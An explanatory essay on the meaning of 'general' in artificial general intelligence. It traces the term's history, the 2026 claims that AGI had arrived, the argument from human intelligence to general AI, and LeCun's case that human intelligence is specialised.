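# If human intelligence is general, is human-like AI general too?

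## What does "general" mean in artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with general abilities, whereas most programs can do only one task or a few. People are the usual example of general intelligence, so some researchers conclude that a machine with a similar range of abilities would be an AGI. That conclusion depends on what "general" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and a person or a machine can be general in one sense but not another.

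The "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from a contrast between people and chess programs. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Unlike Kasparov, it could not hold a conversation or read a newspaper, and it could not have played draughts without a new program. Researchers call such a system narrow AI, however well it performs in its one domain. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "AGI" became popular among colleagues who thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative. She thinks it arbitrarily divided researchers into those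 pursuing the real goal and those wasting their time on limited ones, although some of the limited work, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in an article on future technology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that such a system might be modeled on the brain but didn't have to be.

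The people who popularized the phrase did not know of Gubrud's article. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he wrote to friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same idea. But its natural opposite, "weak AI", poorly describes a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

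The new name was also reminiscent of psychology's general factor, or g, the statistical factor that summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel considers this association an advantage of the term, and Pei Wang, another founder of the field, says in his online introduction, Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, that g inspired the concept. But g fits a little awkwardly with the story about chess, because it concerns how people differ on tests, while the contrast with Deep Blue concerns how many kinds of thing a single mind can do.

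Goertzel treats AGI as an abstract notion that includes no particular human trait, rather than defining it by reference to people. He concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, because every system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. But some systems are more general than others, and in a paper for a 2010 conference he gave a formal definition that distinguishes how general a system's intelligence is from how intelligent the system is. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him calling the human level "an arbitrary point".

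On this view, the human level is a convenient benchmark. Goertzel (2014) reviewed the proposed measures in *Artificial General Intelligence* and concluded that the arrival of human-level AGI may be fairly easy to test for. Suitable tests might include the Turing Test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, or requiring a robot to graduate from a school or university. Measures of partial progress were more controversial. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), including Goertzel, had already taken the same approach in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They first discussed AGI in general, then adopted a pragmatic goal for measuring progress towards it. Schools already examine people, and a machine can sit the same examinations. This is a good reason to measure machines against people, but not a reason to think that generality begins where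 the human range begins.

### Three readings of "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues have surveyed the many definitions of AGI. Most of the disagreement that matters for the argument from human intelligence to human-like AI is over three readings of the word "general".

On the absolute reading, an intelligence is general only if it can solve every problem. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, seems to have this reading in mind when she tells Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly, for example, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Goertzel could accept all of this and still talk about AGI, because he does not require a general intelligence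 to be able to do everything.

In a comparative sense, "general" means wider in range than some other kind of mind. A language model, which is a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text, can translate a letter and also draft a contract, so it is more general than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, and the comparison does not determine how general a system must be to count as AGI. A complete claim of generality must also name the other mind and explain how to count kinds of task, since a chess program that can handle a million positions does not have a million abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that being more general than specialist programs is enough for AGI. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, on the grounds that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly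 trained them to do.

The most common reading in practice is the human-range one, on which a general intelligence can do what people can do. Gubrud's phrase about operations that would otherwise need human intelligence fits this reading. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes a line from the AGI literature that fits it too, about solving problems without restriction to a domain "in the same sense that a human can". OpenAI's definition covers the part of this range that is economically valuable work. On this reading people are general by definition, even if some other possible mind has a wider range.

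The range of human abilities used to define AGI has changed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Machines continued to struggle with physical objects, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. These later definitions left out physical tasks that people can do, such as greasing a car.

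### Being able to do a task and being able to learn it

"Can" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to what someone is able to do now or what they could learn to do. A woman who has never seen a chessboard cannot play chess, but she can learn, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for not knowing the game. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that high-school students who pass calculus do something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but this does not make them more intelligent than their ancestors. They can do it because people have since accumulated knowledge and changed what they teach.

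From the start, some AGI researchers treated learning as central to general intelligence. In his 2002 essay *Essentials of general intelligence*, in the Kurzweil Library, Peter Voss argues that a generally intelligent system is defined by its ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills and apply them appropriately, rather than by how many it has. He includes animal-like ability at a lower level, so a system could have general intelligence while being far less capable than a person.

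If the two distinctions are crossed, "this system is general" can make six different claims.

| Reading of "general" | Able to do it now | Able to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Solves every problem | Could come to solve every problem |
| Comparative | Handles more kinds of task than some other mind, such as a chess program | Picks up more kinds of new skill than that other mind |
| Human-range | Does what people do | Acquires the skills that people can acquire |

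The same mind can count as general under one column but not the other. A newborn can do almost nothing that adults do but will learn to do most of it. A program with ten thousand skills and no way to learn another would count as general only for what it can already do.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) argues that tests of present performance do not separate a system's capacity from its exposure to the material. A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its training never included the relevant material. It may also pass because the material, sometimes including the test items themselves, was in its training data. The paper treats this as a structural fault in judging any system by what it can currently do, which better questions would not remove. The argument is strongest against tests of knowledge. It is weaker against tests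 that give a system something new and record how it does, because these partly measure learning itself.

Researchers also disagree about how much data a system can need for learning and still count as general. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. It would read far less than people do and learn much better. By that standard, people are only moderately good learners, and today's models are not yet general.

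### Three ways of being like a person

"Human-like" is also ambiguous, because a machine can resemble a person in its range of abilities, its level of performance or its inner process. Goertzel and Wang (2007), in *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, described "human-style" and "human-level" intelligence as separate achievements, neither of which any program had reached. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reserve "human-like" for thinking by comparable processes and "human-level" for thinking equally well, and they point out that neither implies the other. The argument from people to AGI mostly concerns range of abilities, so in that argument "human-like AI" means AI with roughly the same range of abilities as a person.

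Systems with a high level of ability but a narrow range are the easiest to find. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better at arithmetic than any person but does nothing else. The first large language models had a wide range but a low level of ability. Users could ask them about almost anything, but the models were barely articulate.

A system can also match the range and level of human abilities without using the human process, and language may be an example. In people, language is a distinct faculty. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not as cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, a model that converses as well as a person, on as many subjects, is organised differently inside.

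A program could closely follow the way people think and still do much worse than a person at most tasks. This could be true of programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which cognitive scientists have been building for decades and whose organisation draws on data about human behaviour and the brain.

### The declarations of 2026

These distinctions had practical consequences in September 2026, when prominent people in the industry began to say that AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly inside other software. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites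 a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term.

Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He had made the same claim in March of that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity is not evidence of generality on any of the three readings. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had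 titled his own essay on Astra "An Alien Mind", a pairing that Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* described as intriguing. Pachocki and Huang need not disagree, since a mind can work in an alien way and still have a person's range of abilities.

The AGI Society, founded by researchers in the field, examined both claims a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

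Those results bear on different senses of "general". OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is evidence of very high ability in one domain. It also reported 41.4% on AutomationBench, so performance is very uneven. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing learning, because a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Even so, the organisers caution against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. These results are strong on the comparative reading, but none of them establishes that Astra covers the human range.

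The society also pointed out that generality is a property of one system, so a company cannot establish it by adding up what several of its models can do. Days after the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

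By late November the declarations were about superintelligence. On 20 November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. It favoured setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes as the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its next class of models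 would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Most of this is about level. Agüera y Arcas had complained in September that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, although a system's level and its generality are separate dimensions. In his post, Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) observed. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots could not match what an eight-year-old does without training. Musk had been praising a proof, but LeCun's objection was about range and how quickly a person learns, which no mathematical proof, however hard, would answer.

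## How does the argument from human generality to general AI run?

Researchers were measuring machines against people decades before anyone used the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered whether machines can think. He replaced the question with a game, because defining "think" by common usage would let an opinion poll settle the answer. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead them. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He thought the game separated a person's physical capacities fairly sharply from their intellectual ones.

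Turing's imitation game made human conversation the standard for thinking, but he did not claim that human intelligence is general. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. Turing had a precise idea of universality, but he applied it to computation. A universal machine can do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of it. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence.

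In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of AI research, proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that creates, copies, changes and destroys physical patterns, which can stand for things or for processes. By "general" they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". They explained that in any real situation, such a system can act in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

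This definition is an early version of the human-range reading, and its clause about limits rules out the absolute reading. The definition leaves out how the system works, which is the subject of the hypothesis. A machine with human scope that was not a symbol system would refute the hypothesis but still be general by Newell and Simon's definition.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had achieved generality in five respects. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, worked with images and sometimes sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", as long as someone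 can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for many purposes.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's case relies mainly on the contrast with narrow systems, so it could succeed even if people were not general. The argument published in *Nature* in February 2026 depends much more on people being general.

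### Chen and colleagues' account

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They began with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and refined it by considering cases such as Einstein, aliens and oracles. They ended up defining general intelligence as having cognitive abilities with enough breadth and depth, where breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly in those domains.

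Chen and colleagues think that any exact threshold for "sufficient" would be arbitrary. They instead use paradigm cases, which are standard examples that a concept clearly covers. People are paradigm cases of general intelligence. A pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however good it is at arithmetic.

The authors also list four things that general intelligence does not require, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California. It does not require perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their knowledge, or universality, since no person can do every cognitive task or control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. It does not have to resemble human intelligence, since the brain is only one possible cognitive architecture, and it does not have to exceed human abilities, as a superintelligence would.

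For evidence, they propose three levels of increasing difficulty:

| Level | What it demands | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people meet it |

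At the lowest level, they could cite a March 2025 study from their own university, UC San Diego. Judges in a Turing test picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real person.

These levels mostly measure depth, and achieving something harder does not by itself make a system broader. If Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, it would belong at the superhuman level. But it would add little to the case for generality on Chen and colleagues' account, which does not require superhuman results for generality.

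### The argument in four premises

Written out in steps, the argument needs four premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. What makes their intelligence general is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities.
3. Some current AI systems have comparable breadth and depth.
4. This is the sense of "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

It follows that some current AI systems are AGI. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one of the premises.

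In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects that the argument begs the question. He distinguishes what it is to have intelligence from how anyone could establish that a machine has it. Premise 2 is about what general intelligence is. Support for premise 3, which is about whether machines have it, depends on what counts as evidence.

Premise 1 sets the threshold for premise 2. Chen and colleagues don't independently specify how much breadth and depth is sufficient, so human intelligence has to serve as the standard. Without premise 1, a critic could set the threshold above anything that people or machines can do.

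### If people are not general

Chen and colleagues assume premise 1 without arguing for it. They say it is coherent to hold that nothing has general intelligence, not even people, but they set that view aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Easwaran thinks this is the important step in the article.

The objection affects two versions of the conclusion differently. In *Nature*, the authors conclude unconditionally that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems exist. Chen gave Johnson a conditional version: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

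If Gopnik is right that no intelligence, natural or artificial, is general, then the flat claim that language models are general is false. The conditional claim, that language models are general if people are, still holds, because it is only a claim that the models are as general as individual people. But concluding from it that language models are general requires the further premise that people are general, which Gopnik denies.

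The conditional is still a substantial claim, because it depends on premises 2 and 3. If general intelligence required forming one's own goals, for example, people might have it while language models did not, and the conditional would be false. The conditional also implies that if current language models lack general intelligence, individual people lack it too. Most of the article's critics would reject that implication, because they think people have something the models lack. Since they disagree with the conditional itself, weakening the unconditional claim to a conditional one does not answer them.

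### What a standard example settles

The inference from people to breadth and depth relies on people being the standard example. Philosophers have studied arguments of this kind since the 1940s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* describes a paradigm case of X as something we are inclined to call "an X if anything is". The philosopher Antony Flew used such cases to defend free will. He argued that some people marry the person they want to, without threats or pressure, and that these marriages are paradigm cases of free action, so free actions exist.

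The same form of argument supports premise 1. Some people hold conversations, plan journeys and learn new trades. If they are paradigm cases of general intelligence, then general intelligence exists. Someone who denies that people have it is probably using the phrase in an unusual sense, such as the absolute one.

Machines raise a further problem, because a word can fit its standard example without anyone having settled which features of the example matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that examining the paradigm cases is not enough to identify these features. It gives the example of the lump of platinum in Paris that once defined the kilogram. Anything of the same weight was a kilogram, whatever its colour or shape, because everyone had agreed that weight was what mattered. There is no such agreement about which features of people matter. A person has broad and deep abilities,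 but also learns from few examples, pursues goals and has a living body. These features nearly always occur together because all the real paradigm cases are people.

The human example supports only three of the four exclusions. If people have general intelligence, and no person has perfection, universality or superintelligence, then general intelligence cannot require any of them. But every person is similar to people, so the example cannot show that general intelligence does not require that similarity. That exclusion needs a separate argument, and the case for general AI depends on it most.

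Chen and colleagues use imagined cases to argue that intelligence requires neither a body nor autonomy. They suggest that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Their example for autonomy is the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers questions accurately but only when asked.

This method is reasonable, but the cases do not settle as much as the argument requires. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that we might call the alien intelligent without calling it generally intelligent. He considers it plausible that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle does at most the first of these. The philosopher Tim Maudlin offers a case of his own, an enormous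 look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It would match a person's answers in every domain, yet he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, we credit others with intelligence when we have good reason to believe that they produce their answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. Both Conner and Maudlin deny premise 2, because they think general intelligence takes more than breadth and depth.

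The chess example in the *Nature* article raises a similar difficulty. Critics say that language models need far more data than children do to learn a concept. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. But if general intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, as Voss and others hold, the faster learner showed more of it, at least in chess. The reply works only if general intelligence is what a system can already do, which is one of the points in dispute.

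The concept may leave other cases undecided. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) compares human intelligence with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a game, a word that people use successfully without a single definition. Suppose aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock. Some people would deny that this was a game because it involves no choices, and others would insist it was one because it is a form of play. Ordinary examples such as chess and football would not settle the argument. If language models are such a case, calling them generally intelligent is partly a decision about how to extend the term.

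### Whether AI has comparable breadth and depth

Some critics could accept the definition and still deny premise 3. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that doing well on benchmarks does not establish general intelligence, even though a general intelligence would presumably do well on them. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material, and the models can then fail in real settings that differ only slightly from the test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a related point in 2023. We assume that a person who passes a well-designed law exam can also handle related questions and tasks, but a model may have been tuned to the exact types of question on the exam, so the same mark is weaker evidence of breadth.

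Part of this objection has since weakened, because GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain as rehearsal of the test questions, although they come from only one family of puzzles. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also require reliability outside curated tests, and goals that persist without a person setting up and correcting each task. Reliability concerns depth, so that requirement bears directly on premise 3. The requirement for persistent goals goes beyond breadth and depth, so it is an objection to premise 2.

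In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) questions whether behaviour supports the same conclusion about a machine as about a person. He argues that we have no alternative explanation of human cognitive behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistical prediction of text, which is enough to explain what the models do. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to judge a system by the signs of intelligence that its engineers designed it to produce. Both can grant that the models perform well across many domains, but they deny that this shows the models have the cognitive abilities that premise 3 attributes to them.

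*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that general intelligence has structural requirements that available benchmarks do not fully assess, so rising scores are not evidence that a system meets them. If these requirements go beyond breadth and depth, this is an objection to the definition, and premise 2 is false. If breadth and depth themselves depend on the requirements, it is an objection to the evidence, and existing scores are not enough to establish premise 3.

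### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

Premise 4 connects Chen and colleagues' account of general intelligence with the established term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that the two match. They think the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it. At Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues start from the cognitive tasks that people can do but later dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive ability, their disembodied alien lacks part of the human range and may fail the definition they started with. Chen and colleagues treat motor control as separable from general intelligence, so they could reply that it is not cognitive, but whether the alien meets their definition would then depend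 on what counts as "cognitive".

In his blog post *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", as though AGI were just general intelligence in a machine. According to Magnus, people adopted "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI because marketing had attached "AI" to all sorts of machine learning. Many now use the term interchangeably with "superintelligence", and it brings to mind fictional robots such as C-3PO and Commander Data. If he is right, a system could be artificial and generally intelligent without being an AGI, much as a crow is a black bird but not a blackbird.

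The history of the term "AGI" partly answers Magnus. Before the marketing he describes, people already used it to distinguish general systems from narrow programs such as Deep Blue, which were called AI in the 1990s. Some later researchers also used it without implying superintelligence. *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, describes an AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. That is close to the informal definition in *Nature*, and Chen and colleagues explicitly separate general intelligence from superintelligence, so they are using "AGI" in an established sense. Magnus is still right that many readers will take the term to mean superintelligence, as the talk of superintelligence in late 2026 suggests, and anyone who thinks the article announces a superintelligence will have misunderstood it.

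Magnus has another objection, which the history does not address. He regards human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer to the article's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues can accept that intelligence involves many abilities, since breadth requires several, but they need to say when one collection of abilities is comparable to another. If a model far exceeds most people at mathematics but falls well short of them at everyday spatial reasoning, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, and the example of a person does not settle that.

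## Is human intelligence general if no mind can solve every problem?

The argument from people to AGI assumes that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected that assumption on a podcast in December 2025. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

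LeCun and Hassabis both accept that computers play chess far better than people, and neither thinks a finite mind can be equally good at everything. They disagree about whether these limits count against calling human intelligence general.

### The case that people are specialised

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the full case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution honed the skills people needed to survive in the physical world. The things people find easy are the ones that mattered for survival, and they may not be simple. Walking across a cluttered room feels much easier than playing chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox.

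Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet he is much worse than the best programs, and it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to people lacking the memory and speed to search through the tree of possible moves. In February 2026 he also said that people are bad at planning routes and solving equations and that computers are good at both, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

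All of this is about depth. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but nobody concluded that it was more general than he was. People's ability to play chess at all matters more for breadth, since evolution did not prepare them for it. Hassabis makes a similar point in his reply. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, along with everything from science to the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

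Still, the chess example shows that a claim of generality has to specify a level of performance. Almost anyone can make legal moves in a new game after reading the rules, and a critic could fairly say that this kind of breadth is easy to achieve. People come much closer to the best possible performance at seeing and walking than at arithmetic, as one would expect if evolution had specialised the human mind.

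Goldfeder and colleagues add that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. LeCun had already illustrated the idea with a gas in a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's AI Podcast. A complete description of a gas would give the position and momentum of every molecule, but physicists use a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the rest as heat or entropy. LeCun thinks the molecules may be moving in some highly structured way that people are not wired to perceive. He may be right, but a blind spot that nobody can perceive can't be used as evidence that people are narrow. We do have evidence of other limits, such as those in chess and route planning, but people have noticed these and built machines to get around them.

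Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise definitions of AGI that refer to people. They think a definition should be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent, because a definition limited to human tasks, and only cognitive ones, does not define anything general. They also think it is circular to argue this way, because people who do so define generality in human terms and then present humanity as its paradigm.

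The charge of inconsistency holds only on the absolute reading of "general", which requires the ability to solve every problem. Hassabis was using the human-range reading, and his definition is consistent on that reading. The charge of circularity is more serious. If "general" just means "having the human range", then "people are general" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about people from it. The claim is informative only if "general" means something that people could have failed to be.

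### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues support their view with the No Free Lunch theorem, citing David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 paper on optimisation. In 1996, Wolpert had published a version for learning, in which he showed that no learning method beats any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

Suppose a gardener wants to know whether an unfamiliar seed will sprout at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. A function is a complete list of answers, one for each temperature. Each temperature has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. The gardener tries the first three temperatures, and the seed sprouts at 10, fails at 20 and sprouts at 30. Only two of the sixteen functions fit these results, one in which the seed sprouts at 40 degrees and one in which it doesn't. Whichever answer she guesses for 40 degrees,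 she will be right about one function and wrong about the other.

The same is true of all eight possible sets of results at the first three temperatures, so every guessing rule is right for eight of the sixteen functions. A rule that follows the pattern in the results does no better than one that goes against it.

This result depends on giving all sixteen functions equal weight, which means the first three answers don't help predict the fourth. But suppose that the answer for real seeds changes at most once as the temperature rises, as it does in eight of the sixteen functions. If the gardener guesses that the seed will do the same at 40 degrees as it did at 30, she will be right for six of those eight.

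| Functions | Guess the same answer as at 30 degrees | Guess the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 that change at most once | 6 right | 2 right |
| The 8 that change more than once | 2 right | 6 right |
| All 16 | 8 right | 8 right |

Her rule averages 50% only because the theorem's average gives erratic functions as much weight as regular ones. The world is much more like the first row of the table. Objects keep their shape, neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar colours, and a plant that was poisonous yesterday is usually poisonous today. A learner that expects such regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems.

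The theorem refutes the absolute reading, because no method can be the best at every possible problem. But it cannot show that people are narrow. Averaged over all functions, people do no better than chance, and neither does Deep Blue or any future AI. Since this average is the same for every learner, we can't use it to judge which of them is more general. Hassabis concedes that, in practice, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning to solve.

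Goldfeder and colleagues also put the point in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it. This is a separate argument, about resources, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. Often one share serves several tasks, as when someone who learns arithmetic for shopkeeping also uses it for carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

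How far specialists beat generalists therefore depends on how much tasks have in common. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong gives a toy model in which a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored out of 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose it takes the same effort to build a mind that scores 10 on everything as one that scores 100, 5 and 5. The balanced mind has a power of 1,000 and the specialist 2,500, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. But this result comes entirely from the effort levels Armstrong chose.

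Game-playing programs provide some mixed evidence. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the chess program Deep Blue with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Deep Blue's methods were of no use for Go. A variant of AlphaGo's more general methods outperformed specialized chess programs, breaking previous records, and also did very well at Atari video games. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that such methods succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks. That is true, but people may well learn in the same way.

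### Counting the functions a brain can represent

In the 2019 interview, LeCun gave what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that people are specialised. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task means saying whether some pattern is present. The task is then a function that assigns yes or no to every combination of active fibres. LeCun asked how many such functions there are and how many a brain could compute.

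Two fibres have four combinations and sixteen functions. Three fibres have eight combinations and 256 functions. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 combinations and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (The interview transcript gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of combinations.) LeCun concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions and that people are "ridiculously specialized".

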